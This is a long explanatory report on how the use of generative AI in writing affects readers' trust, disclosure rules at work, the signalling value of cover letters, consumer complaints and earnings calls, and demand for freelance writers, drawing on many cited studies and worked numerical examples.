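Across 990 evaluations, readers generally rated authors as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable after learning that the authors had used AI. The drop was largest for social and interpersonal writing, and smaller among readers who knew more about AI. Because participants answered the same questions before and after learning about the AI use, some may have changed their ratings because the researchers seemed to expect it. The experiment also had no group that learned about the AI use before reading, so it can't show that late disclosure is worse than early disclosure.

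In real workplaces, people may never learn that someone has noticed their use of AI. The owner of a small handyman business told an interviewer about realizing that the company's graphic designer was "just using AI". The owner didn't confront the designer, who had no chance to explain. Instead, the owner began writing requests as if they were prompts, and thought the business "ought to just skip the middleman".

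### Whether readers and software can tell

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found that 4,600 participants could not reliably identify AI-written self-descriptions from professional, hospitality and dating profiles. Many took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although AI text contained them too. The researchers used these beliefs to produce AI text that readers considered more human than text written by people.

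Those experiments used models older than ChatGPT. Readers now look for other clues, such as long dashes and the word "delve", but most still do poorly. The LinkedIn users Joos and colleagues tested did no better than chance, and the employees who tried to tell their CEO's writing from an AI's did only slightly better.

Some people are much better at recognizing AI-written text. In a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, five people who often used LLMs for writing judged whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or by AI, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. But an article offers far more evidence than a six-line email, and the recipient of an email usually judges it alone. The result mainly suggests that a sender shouldn't count on fooling a colleague who uses the same chatbot every day.

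Senders can also overestimate how well readers recognize AI-assisted work. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research by Hwang and colleagues in which workers assumed that clients could tell when AI had been used, so they did little to disclose it, although the clients wanted to be told. Each side could easily think the other dishonest or naive.

Detection software has improved since the early tests on essays by non-native speakers, and the detector in the newspaper study was rarely wrong about human texts. Even so, how far anyone can rely on an accusation depends on how common AI drafts are. Suppose AI drafted 200 of 1,000 emails:

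| Who judges | AI drafts caught | Human emails wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader who is right 60% of the time | 120 | 320 | 73% |
| A detector that catches 90% of AI drafts and wrongly flags 1% of human emails | 180 | 8 | 4% |

Almost three out of four of the reader's accusations would be wrong, because human-written emails far outnumber AI-written ones. The detector does far better, but a company that ran 1,000 emails a day through it would still falsely accuse eight people daily. Its real error rate could be higher, since detectors are least accurate on short texts. Even a correct result wouldn't show whether the sender had checked the email before sending it.

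### Suspicion of people who wrote unaided

People who write without AI can face the same penalty as those who use it. Human hosts wrote all the profiles in the Airbnb experiments, but participants suspected that AI had written some of them. When the experts in *LLM or Human?* weren't told who had written a summary, they began looking for robotic phrasing and typical AI words instead of judging the science.

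Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed Microsoft employees, 76 of whom treated stock phrasing or formatting as a sign that nobody had reviewed the text. One said that long dashes sometimes made the information itself seem untrustworthy. But many people write that way without AI.

There don't seem to be any figures on how often people wrongly suspect a colleague of using AI to write an email. Experiments suggest that such a suspicion would be harmful, because people rate identical work lower when they believe AI was involved. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers judge the same piece of computer code. Those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. If the same is true of writing, a false suspicion would hurt these groups more.

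Some workers now adapt their writing to avoid suspicion of AI use. One interviewee removes filler from AI-written reports and sometimes adds a grammatical error so that colleagues "know I'm human". An early childhood educator deletes the long dashes. These edits make familiar clues less useful, because the people most determined to hide AI use will remove them, and careful writers who like dashes have no reason to stop using them.

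### What workers hide

These two workers and the handyman appear in a collection of 1,250 interviews that Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analyze in *The Fabricated Front*. Anthropic used its Claude model to interview 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. The three Berkeley researchers used another model, GPT-5.4, to sort the transcripts by five kinds of "opacity", each of which makes it harder for others to judge something they would normally infer from a person's work.

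| Kind | What others can no longer judge | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Whether the words reflect the sender's own views and personality | 61.8% |
| Provenance | Whether the sender can explain and defend the work | 45.1% |
| Investment | How much labor went into it | 38.1% |
| Vulnerability | Whether the person was unsure | 30.4% |
| Attention | Whether the person was really reading or listening | 9.4% |

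The voice figure of three in five includes workers who mentioned using AI for emails but didn't discuss whether the result sounded like them, so it overstates how many worry about sounding like a machine. Workers raised the issue explicitly in 29 percent of the voice cases, or about 18 percent of all interviews.

Van Nuenen and colleagues' main finding is that workers protect authorship much more than they reveal how little labor went into something. Voice and provenance concern authorship, while the other three kinds concern labor. Excluding mixed cases, workers resisted opacity in 344 of 808 authorship cases (43 percent) and 50 of 872 labor cases (6 percent).

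One software developer finished a task in 16 minutes with AI, did not tell the employer and kept the rest of the day free. The company's developers discuss their AI tools openly with each other but hide them from management. The same person can therefore disclose AI use to one audience and conceal it from another, so classifying people as simply one or the other would be inaccurate.

The researchers suggest that ease of detection explains part of the difference. An email can contain phrases that reveal the use of AI, but a finished memo doesn't show how many hours it took. Employers also tend to judge people by what they deliver, so workers can think of the effort they save as efficiency and see no need to disclose it.

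The 6 percent is probably better evidence of silence than of deliberate deception. The researchers counted any practice that created or allowed opacity, so a worker who turned to AI when stuck could count as hiding uncertainty without thinking of it that way. The interviews lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, which left little time to find out what people intended.

Using a model to code the transcripts seems to be a smaller problem. Two people also coded 50 of them and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 83 and 86 percent of the judgments about whether each kind was present. Agreement was poor for provenance, but the gap between authorship and labor appeared in both people's codes. Talking to an AI may also have made some workers more candid than they would be with a manager.

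### What colleagues expect

Recipients seem to care more about whether the sender checked the work than about whether AI wrote it. Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534, of whom 991 gave a usable answer to an optional question about good and bad practice.

| What they wanted or described | Respondents | Share of the 991 |
|---|---|---|
| The sender reads and verifies the work | 630 | 63.6% |
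| The sender understands it and can answer for it | 216 | 21.8% |
| Senders who skip checking or cutting move work onto the reader | 187 | 18.9% |
| The sender says that AI was involved, and how much | 118 | 11.9% |
| The sender says what they checked | 48 | 4.8% |

The 18.9 percent is a share of the people who answered the question. As a share of everyone surveyed, it would be 12 percent. Because the question was open-ended, the answers show only what came to mind first, and the 88 percent who didn't mention disclosure may still want it.

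Colleagues want the sender to check AI-generated work, cut what the reader doesn't need and take responsibility for the rest. They don't accept a note asking them to verify the content as a substitute. Fourteen people objected to such notes, and one compared the practice to "subcontracting the work to ME". These notes are honest about the use of AI, but they also show that the sender didn't bother to check the content.

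Another 50 respondents, or 5 percent, rejected special disclosure or thought people should instead have to justify not using AI. One interviewee thought employees should have to disclose their AI use and managers should have to say how much thought they expect when they assign a task. That seems sensible, since an employee who doesn't know whether a rough AI outline is enough can easily misjudge what to send.

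Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people in Pakistani education, mostly teachers. Participants also took a statement about AI use to indicate whether the teacher had reviewed the work. Several government-school teachers thought checking wasn't always enough. They marked quizzes themselves even when an answer key was available, because they expected students to want to see that the teacher had made an effort.

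### Rules employers could adopt

The simplest rule is to disclose every use of AI. In 2023, the City of Boston's interim guidelines told employees to disclose when they had used AI to generate content and to name the model. If everyone followed such a rule, it could reduce the trust penalty for disclosure, since the Airbnb experiments found no loss of trust when participants were told that AI had written every profile.

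Universal disclosure works less well for email. Outlook and Gmail now have AI built in, and Anthony Coman asks in HR Reporter's *Using AI for internal communications?* how much AI help a sender should have before declaring it. A label that covers both a corrected comma and an AI draft the sender never read tells the recipient very little. If some people ignore the rule, those who obey it are trusted less than those who don't. Schilke and Reimann recommend enforcing mandatory disclosure with AI detectors, but detectors are least reliable on short emails.

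Van Nuenen and colleagues also oppose universal disclosure. They predict that employees would add the required labels but still hide what managers most want to know, such as how long the work took. They want employers to specify which parts of a job a person must do and who is entitled to check.

A second option is to set rules by type of message. Similarly, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a label on published AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An employer could require disclosure for client reports, ignore AI use in meeting reminders and keep AI out of personal feedback. Coman advises managers not to use AI for performance reviews, except perhaps to process background data.

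This approach matches what readers care about, but disclosure does the most damage in the messages where they care most. Linjuan Rita Men, a public relations researcher, compared a real video of a CEO with an AI-generated double. Viewers found the double about as authentic as the real CEO, but far less authentic when a label revealed it. A manager who has to put such a label on a thank-you note will probably write the note without AI or not send one. A disclosure rule for personal messages therefore mostly discourages managers from using AI, and an employer who wants that could simply ask them to write these messages themselves.

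The third option is to hold senders responsible for what they send, however they wrote it. Under the Australian government's 2023 interim guidance on public AI tools, staff should be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions. This option is the closest to what most of the Microsoft respondents asked for. It's also easier to enforce than disclosure, because a manager can ask where a figure came from without proving that AI was involved.

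Holding the sender responsible isn't enough for a reader who wants to know whether the praise in an email is the manager's own. It also leaves recipients to discover what the sender didn't check. For longer documents, Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a short summary of who is accountable, what AI contributed, what someone checked and which questions remain open. A report could say, "AI drafted the summary, and I checked the figures against the March accounts." Such a note would be excessive for a leave request, where Dana only needs the right dates.

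For most workplace writing, taking responsibility for the text and noting how it was checked when the stakes are high seems better than labeling everything AI helped write. This may not protect the sender from losing trust, though. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people said that a human had reviewed the AI's output, and no one seems to have tested whether describing the specific checks works better.

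Employers can also try to make AI use seem normal. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* advises managers to use it openly. But some employees already feel pressure to use AI. One Microsoft respondent described colleagues putting all their work through it and added, "I do too, because they tell me to." If such a company also requires disclosure, its employees are trusted less for following instructions. The company could instead announce that it drafts routine messages with AI, so that individual senders don't have to explain a decision they didn't make.

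## Applications, complaints and company statements as signals

An employer reading a stranger's application has to rely much more on the writing itself than a manager reading an email from an employee they have worked with for years. A bank employee reading a complaint and an investor listening to a chief executive may not know much more about the person, so they also have to rely more on the words.

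### Why a good letter carried information

To tailor a cover letter, an applicant has to read the advertisement closely, work out what the employer needs and connect it to their own experience. This is easier for someone who knows the work, and someone who really wants the job minds the effort less. The economist Michael Spence set out the general idea in 1973 that a signal can separate strong candidates from weak ones if the weak ones find it harder to produce.

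Suppose a tailored letter costs a strong applicant 1 unit of effort and a weak applicant 5, and an interview is worth 3 to either of them. The gain from writing the letter is:

> strong applicant: 3 − 1 = 2
>
> weak applicant: 3 − 5 = −2

Only strong applicants write a tailored letter, so the employer can interview everyone who sends one and ignore the rest. This works even if the job involves no writing.

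Now suppose AI cuts the cost to 0.5 for everyone. Either applicant would gain 2.5 from an interview, so they all send tailored letters. If 20 of 100 applicants are strong and the employer has time for 20 interviews, all 20 used to go to strong applicants. With 100 good letters to choose from, the employer is picking at random and will interview about 4 strong applicants. Each applicant has a 20 percent chance of an interview, so the expected gain is:

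> 0.2 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.1

Writing the letter is still worthwhile, but only barely, and only if the employer discards generic ones. Strong applicants' gain has fallen from 2 to 0.1, while weak applicants' gain has risen from 0 to 0.1.

The letter loses only part of its value if writing one with AI still costs weak applicants more than strong ones. If a letter costs strong applicants 0.2 units and weak ones 2, weak applicants would send letters until there were 30 for the 20 interviews, because a two-in-three chance of an interview is worth exactly 2 units to them. Two-thirds of the letters would still come from strong applicants, so the employer would do worse than before but much better than by picking at random.

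### Cover letters on a freelancing site

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for such a signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. They studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. An LLM scored proposals on criteria such as whether the freelancer had read the job post and avoided boilerplate. Proposals that freelancers had copied almost word for word from their other applications got no points for tailoring.

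Before ChatGPT, a tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to care about tailoring, because it predicted how much time a freelancer had put into the application, and that time predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job.

After LLMs became common, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion of the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time to write tended to be more tailored.

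*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the April 2023 launch of that tool, which writes a proposal in one click from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Employers can't see who used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. Only subscribers to certain plans had access, so the researchers could compare how proposals changed for freelancers with and without access.

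Using the tool raised the tailoring of freelancers' proposals by 1.3 standard deviations, measured by how closely a proposal's keywords matched the job post. Freelancers who had written the least tailored proposals before gaining access improved most, which narrowed the differences in tailoring that employers had relied on as a signal.

After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a callback (an employer contacting the freelancer for a private conversation) fell by 52 percent. The drop appeared in the first month and was larger among experienced employers. The correlation also fell for proposals written without the tool, so freelancers who still tailored their own got less credit for it.

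This part of the study compares the whole market before and after the launch, with no similar market as a control. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the launch, and it may have caused some of the drop. That makes this particular tool's effect harder to judge, but it doesn't weaken the case that AI made tailored letters less informative.

To estimate who would lose work if proposals revealed nothing about ability, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market from pre-ChatGPT data and simulated that case. Employers would hire freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages would fall by 5 percent. Abler freelancers tend to have higher costs, so they would win fewer jobs when competition shifts to price. Employers would end up about as well off as before, because lower prices would make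 up for less able hires.

These figures describe an extreme case that no one has observed. The researchers inferred freelancers' ability from their prices and the effort they put into proposals. The simulated employers had no new ways to screen applicants, such as tests.

Overall hiring outcomes have so far changed much less than cover letters. Cui and colleagues found no evidence of a change in interviews, hires, completed jobs or wages. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the hiring rate after ChatGPT was 97 percent of its earlier level and the job completion rate was 99 percent. Employers could be hiring about as many people but choosing worse ones, as the simulation predicts. But if they were hiring much weaker coders, one might expect more jobs to fail. LLMs may have helped those coders finish, or completion may be too crude a measure to show the difference. The evidence that cover letters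 lost much of their value is strong, while the effect on who gets hired is plausible but unproven.

### Help with résumés and job posts

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labor market and offered a random group software that found common errors and suggested corrections. That group's résumés had fewer spelling and grammar mistakes, mostly because weak writers improved, and employers hired more people from the group. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. If mistakes were a reliable sign of poor work, employers who hired people with corrected résumés should have been less satisfied.

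The experiment measured what happens when only some people get help. In the numerical example, if one weak applicant had AI, that person would get an interview for half a unit of effort and gain 2.5, because the employer would still trust tailored letters. If all 100 applicants had AI, the gain would shrink to 0.1. So writing help can improve a person's chances in an experiment even if giving it to everyone would leave most people no better off.

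Unlike a tool that writes a whole proposal, the résumé software only corrected the language, and the jobs and skills listed still came from the jobseeker. Clearer writing can help an employer notice real experience, even when other applicants write clearly too. A generated proposal can make a freelancer seem more interested in the job, and better informed about it, than they are. Hiring may therefore become more accurate when software corrects an applicant's text but less accurate when it generates the text. A laboratory experiment by Cowgill and colleagues found that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

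Editing may restore some of the lost information. Most freelancers submitted the tool's proposals with little or no change. When they spent one standard deviation longer on editing, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is large compared with the average of about 0.44 percent for AI-assisted proposals. But freelancers probably edit more when a job suits them, so this doesn't prove that editing won the extra offers.

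A job post is also a signal, because an employer who takes the time to write one is probably serious about hiring. Wiles and Horton studied a similar platform where employers could have generative AI write their job posts. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, employers posted more jobs but made no more hires, probably because the tool attracted posts from employers who were unsure about hiring and wouldn't otherwise have posted.

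Job posts that never lead to a hire waste applicants' time. On Freelancer.com, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterward. Applicants in the later period spent about 1.1 minutes on each application, so a post that led to no hire could take up more than an hour of their combined time. AI has made applying quicker, but the average application in the later period was only 45 percent as likely to win the job as before.

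### Complaints to financial companies

Unlike a job offer, one customer's refund doesn't necessarily come at another's expense. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied more than 1.1 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards them to the companies concerned. After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3 percent of the cases that a detector classified as very likely AI-written and 39.9 percent of those it classified as very likely human-written.

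People who use ChatGPT may have different problems from people who don't, so this gap of 9.4 percentage points isn't necessarily due to AI. The researchers tried to isolate AI's effect with a method called instrumental variables. Complaints were more likely to be AI-written in zip codes with better internet access and in those where more residents spoke a language other than English at home. If these characteristics affect relief only by making people more likely to use an LLM, any extra relief they predict must come from the LLM. Using this method and adjusting for each complaint's subject and content, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

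The assumption is hard to prove. Neither characteristic predicted relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports it, but something else could have changed in the same areas afterward. The researchers acknowledge that LLMs may also have encouraged people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have.

They therefore ran three experiments in which ChatGPT edited real complaints without changing the facts. Participants imagined handling the complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money.

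| Participants | Number | Average increase after editing |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 301 | 0.31 |
| People with finance experience | 303 | 0.32 |
| People with finance experience, edited and original complaints of equal length | 406 | 0.17 |

In a pilot study with the same scale, complaints that had won money in real life scored only about 0.5 points higher than those that hadn't. The increases from better wording were between a third and three-fifths of that difference. The experiments are stronger evidence that wording matters than of how much it matters to a bank, because none of the participants had real money to give away.

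Shin and colleagues call LLMs an equalizer because the people who used them would otherwise have been less likely to get relief. A customer with a valid claim and poor English may now get the refund that a more fluent customer would have received anyway. That would make decisions fairer, because writing skill should have no bearing on whether a bank owes someone money. In hiring, however, the same leveling makes it harder to find the best candidate.

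### Whether the advantage lasts

The complaints in the study end in March 2024, when the detector classified fewer than 10 percent of them as AI-written. Whether AI-written complaints keep their advantage as more people use AI depends on why they have it. If clear writing helps employees understand a case, every customer can benefit at once. If professional writing makes a customer seem more credible or more likely to take the matter further, the benefit should fade as everyone starts to sound professional. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because editing a complaint for either clarity or professionalism improved both.

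Newer complaint data won't easily settle the question. The CFPB (2026) reports that complaints rose from about 1.7 million in 2023 to 6.6 million in 2025, but AI may not be the cause. In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, McKenna (2026) found that three in five complaint texts from 2025 matched another complaint word for word. An LLM usually words each letter differently, so exact copies suggest that people were sending templates.

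Relief has also become much rarer for reasons unrelated to writing. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, reports that the share of complaining servicemembers who got relief fell from 35.4 to 7.4 percent in the year to November 2025, and blames the bureau's new leadership. If companies now deny relief to nearly everyone, the 6.9-point advantage has very likely shrunk, regardless of how companies view AI.

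Some people who handle complaints elsewhere have become wary of AI-written ones. A Labour Party official who handles correspondence estimates that AI is involved in half the emails the party receives, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's reporting. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* calls the resulting problem at British public bodies "AI clog". *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that complaints to Ireland's data protection regulator have also surged, and that it now asks people to "submit something short and to the point".

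Length seems to be a large part of the problem. Buck (2026), in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, argues that AI produces long, authoritative-looking complaints with much less evidence than their complexity suggests. Buck runs a financial company, which has to answer such complaints. But Couch-Friedman (2026), who helps travelers get their money back, also thinks AI-written complaints tend to fail, as she explains in *Using AI to write complaint letters?*. Neither source measures this, and people who handle disputes for a living probably remember the worst letters. Still, their views suggest that long, formal complaints may already be less impressive than they were, and that a short one with the dates and receipts should work better.

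Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators build LLM help into their complaint forms. If a regulator introduced it for a random half of users and later for everyone, researchers could see whether the advantage disappeared once all complaints were well written.

### Earnings calls and risk reports

On quarterly earnings calls, managers of listed companies read a prepared presentation and then take questions from analysts. Comparing the two parts is useful because managers can draft the presentation with AI but have to answer questions on the spot.

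*The Penalty of AI-assisted Disclosure*, a paper by Jujun Huang of Binghamton University and colleagues at two other universities, compares companies' presentations and live answers. The presentations were strongly similar across companies, while the live answers stayed distinct, according to Ammann (2026) in *Will AI make corporate communication sound the same?* When a company's language was more like that of others, the stock market's first reaction tended to be more negative. Huang attributes this to investors taking generic language as a sign that the company has little new to report.

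Ammann gives no figures, so it isn't clear whether the market penalty is large enough for a company to worry about. It is also uncertain whether the language causes the penalty. A company with a bad quarter may choose vague, standard language to play down the results, and its shares would have fallen anyway.

*The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* (Irons, 2025) also found a contrast between speech and script, using two commercial AI detectors on call transcripts. After GPT-4's release in early 2023, AI-like text became significantly more common in prepared remarks but not in managers' answers. The AI-like text was more positive and expressed less uncertainty than other text, but share prices were more closely related to the tone of the other text. Investors may pay less attention to optimism that a chatbot would have added anyway.

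Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a similar pattern in more than 5 million sentences from 2019 to 2024, taken from the sections of annual reports where US companies list their risks. Sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read but less specific to the company. In the minutes after they were published, trading volumes were lower and prices moved less.

The study found 38 percent more AI-generated sentences after ChatGPT's launch than before it. The detection method must therefore have flagged many sentences from before the launch, most of which people presumably wrote. So the method may partly measure boilerplate, whether people or AI wrote it, and investors had reasons to ignore boilerplate long before AI.

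*More Than Human* reaches a much more favorable conclusion from earnings calls between 2015 and 2024. When calls contained more AI-generated language, share prices responded more strongly to earnings news, analysts' forecasts were more accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower. All three suggest that investors learned more. The benefits were greater when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less AI text.

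This doesn't directly contradict Huang's result, which concerns whether prices rose or fell and how similar companies sounded. It's harder to reconcile with Irons and the study of risk reports, which both found weaker responses to AI text. AI could make a rambling chief executive easier to follow but remove useful detail from a careful one's remarks. If so, the average effect would depend on which companies were studied. Differences between AI detectors could also explain the disagreement. The evidence that scripts have changed more than live answers is stronger than the evidence on how this affects share prices.

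### What readers turn to instead

Investors can focus more on the question session of earnings calls. According to IR Impact's *Anatomy of the modern earnings call* (2026), this session often takes up more than half of a call, and a trading strategy based on how evasively managers answered has made money. Roughly 22 percent of public companies don't formally rehearse the session, and nearly half spend two hours or less preparing for it.

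That probably won't last if investors come to rely on live answers, because managers can ask a chatbot to predict analysts' questions and draft replies, then practice the replies until they sound spontaneous. Live answers would still reveal something, since no one can prepare for every follow-up question, but the first answer to an obvious question could become as polished as the script.

Employers can also talk to applicants or test them. A test works if weak applicants still find it much harder than strong ones do. A supervised hour of coding meets that condition if the employer controls which tools applicants use. A take-home assignment may not, because an applicant can give it to the same chatbot that wrote the cover letter. On Freelancer.com, employers can split a job into stages and pay for each separately, so a small first stage could serve as a test.

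Tests and conversations take the employer's time as well as the applicant's. An employer with 63 applications for a $100 job can't talk to everyone, so they need a quicker way to make a shortlist. Employers on Freelancer.com increasingly seem to rely on track records. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between callbacks and freelancers' reputation scores, which summarize their past work on the site, rose by 22 percent after the AI tool's launch.

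A track record is hard to fake, but it's a poor substitute for the information employers used to get from the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers can see explain only about 3 percent of the variation in freelancers' ability. And people who have yet to get their first job on the site have no track record. They sent 13 percent of applications before ChatGPT and 21 percent afterward. A talented newcomer could once make up for this with a carefully written proposal. Now that everyone's proposal looks careful, the newcomer may have to offer a very low price to get a first review.

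## Writing jobs and writing skill

Freelance writers sell the text itself, whereas freelance coders need good writing only for the proposals that win them work. After ChatGPT's release, clients could produce a passable blog post or product description themselves, and demand for freelance writing fell within months. The evidence on writers with permanent jobs is much more limited.

### Freelance writing after ChatGPT

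Freelance sites show the effects of a new technology early because clients buy short, separate pieces of work. A company that no longer needs to buy blog posts can stop ordering them. An employee's job, by contrast, combines many tasks, such as answering email and attending meetings, and employment contracts are slow to change, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out.

Several research teams have compared writing with work that ChatGPT should affect less. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on the site Upwork. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job posts on a large, unnamed site. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than 3 million posts into 116 groups by required skills,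 then used GPT-4o, with human checks, to decide which kinds of work an LLM could replace.

| Study | Measure | Comparison group | Data end | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Monthly jobs per freelancer in writing and editing | Freelancers in less affected occupations | April 2023 | −2% |
| Hui and colleagues | Monthly earnings of the same freelancers | Freelancers in less affected occupations | April 2023 | −5.2% |
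| Demirci and colleagues | Posts for writing jobs | Data entry, audio and video jobs | July 2023 | −30% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts in 12 replaceable skill groups, including writing and translation | 45 skill groups that LLMs hardly affect | September 2023 | −25% |

The 2 percent in the first row is misleadingly low. Hui and colleagues transformed the job counts in a way that approximates percentage changes only when the numbers are large, and most freelancers on the site get no new job in a typical month. The same paper reports that writers' chance of getting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth. Those who did get work had about 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together:

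> 0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86

That is roughly 14 percent fewer jobs per writer. Writers leaving the site may explain part of the remaining gap between this and 30 percent. Hui and colleagues could follow only freelancers who still had a profile in April 2023, and if others had left, more of the remaining work would have gone to those who stayed.

The 30 percent depends on what Demirci and colleagues compared writing with, because posts fell in every category. They measured the average logarithm of weekly posts per country, which dropped by 0.49 for writing, 0.24 for data entry, and 0.07 each for audio and video:

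> average drop in the comparison group = (0.24 + 0.07 + 0.07) ÷ 3 = 0.13
>
> extra drop for writing = 0.49 − 0.13 = 0.36
>
> e^−0.36 = 0.70, or a 30 percent fall

The fall would be about 22 percent compared with data entry alone and about 34 percent compared with video alone. All of these declines are large, so the conclusion is the same whichever comparison is used.

Teutloff and colleagues' estimate of a 25 percent decline rests on the assumption that, without ChatGPT, demand for writing and translation would have grown as fast as demand for unaffected work. Posts for replaceable work actually fell by only 7 percent, while posts in the unaffected groups increased. The decline was concentrated in jobs of one to three weeks. Posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59 percent relative to unaffected work, and posts for real estate writing fell by 52 percent. These texts are short and normally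 use stock phrases, and the client already knows the facts, so a chatbot's draft may be good enough.

Fewer job posts don't necessarily mean fewer hires, since only about a quarter of the posts in Demirci and colleagues' data led to one. But *AI and Jobs* (2023) counts only filled posts, and it reports a relative fall of about 24 percent for professional and business writing.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

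The decline seems to have continued. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) report that job posts for content writing on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Over the following year, content writing fell from 1.84 to 1.27 percent of all posts, a drop of almost a third. Professional and business writing fell from 0.51 to 0.41 percent.

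These are shares, so they would also fall if other work grew, and the share of posts for mobile app development did rise a lot. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in how people see AI's effect on freelancers. They don't estimate what would have happened without AI. They also sorted a sample of ChatGPT conversations, excluding schoolwork, into Upwork's categories, and the same two kinds of writing made up about a quarter of the sample. The data don't link these ChatGPT users to former clients, so they can't show whether those clients now write their own copy with ChatGPT.

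*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) uses a comparison group and follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers in all fields up to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, such as translation, demand in the last four quarters was 9.6 percent lower relative to unexposed work. The average for the whole period since ChatGPT's release was 7 percent, so the effect was still growing. The calculation probably understates the fall because most freelancers had no new contract in most quarters, which is much the same problem as with Hui and colleagues' 2 percent. Siddiq and Zhang give no separate figure for writing. Everyone in the sample had already found work by 2022, so the results don't cover people who have tried to enter the market since then.

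Newcomers may also be having the hardest time in ordinary employment. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) describes payroll research in which employment in occupations highly exposed to AI fell sharply for early-career workers relative to older workers. Experienced workers' employment was broadly stable, and wages changed little. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose Danish sample included journalists, found almost no average effect on pay or hours.

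Neither result is specific to writers, but both are reasons not to treat a 30 percent fall in freelance posts as an estimate of how many writers have lost their jobs. For example, a marketing department whose staff writers produce more with AI may stop hiring freelancers but keep all of its staff writers.

### Fewer jobs and lower pay

A writer can lose income by getting fewer jobs or by earning less for each one. The evidence for fewer jobs is much stronger. Hui and colleagues estimate that earnings fell by 5.1 percent among writers who still got work in a given month, but the margin of error includes no change.

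Growing competition among freelancers is likely to put pressure on prices. According to *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), the number of freelancers in affected markets fell less than demand, so each job drew more bids. Demirci and colleagues also found more competition, which The Decoder reports as an 8.57 percent increase in applications per post for work that AI can automate.

Clients have also become more likely to choose cheaper freelancers. In the last four quarters of Siddiq and Zhang's data, demand for higher-priced freelancers in the most exposed fields fell by about 8 percent relative to lower-priced ones, beyond any such shift in unexposed fields. The data don't show whether anyone cut their rates, because they include only one posted rate per person, from March 2026. But average pay can fall even if all rates stay the same. Suppose one writer charges $30 an hour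 and another $60, and each gets five one-hour jobs, for an average of $45. If clients move two of the $60 jobs to the cheaper writer, the average falls to $39, and the more expensive writer loses 40 percent of their income.

Skill hasn't protected freelancers. Hui and colleagues found no sign that writers with better records lost less, and some evidence that they lost more. Siddiq and Zhang found that freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage in exposed fields. Both results fit Noy and Zhang's finding that ChatGPT narrows the gap between weaker and stronger writers. A client who expects similar text from everyone has little reason to pay more. Or established writers may have kept their prices high when a nearly free alternative appeared.

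### From composing to checking and repairing

Writers who keep their jobs may find that the work has changed. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 people in North America who write for a living, including poets, journalists, technical writers and SEO editors (who adapt web text for search engines). Some respondents described the change in their own words.

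One editor in advertising and public relations works with writers who now draft with AI. Having to "put a personal/human flair on things" takes the editor almost more effort than editing did before. A health care copywriter doing contract work for an agency that requires AI finds that some pieces take much less effort, but has less room for creative input than five years ago and puts less energy into the work. A technical writer was happier, because tools now handle proofreading, fact-checking and the first outline, leaving more time for higher-value work. Fact-checking seems risky to hand over, because drafting tools can themselves introduce errors.

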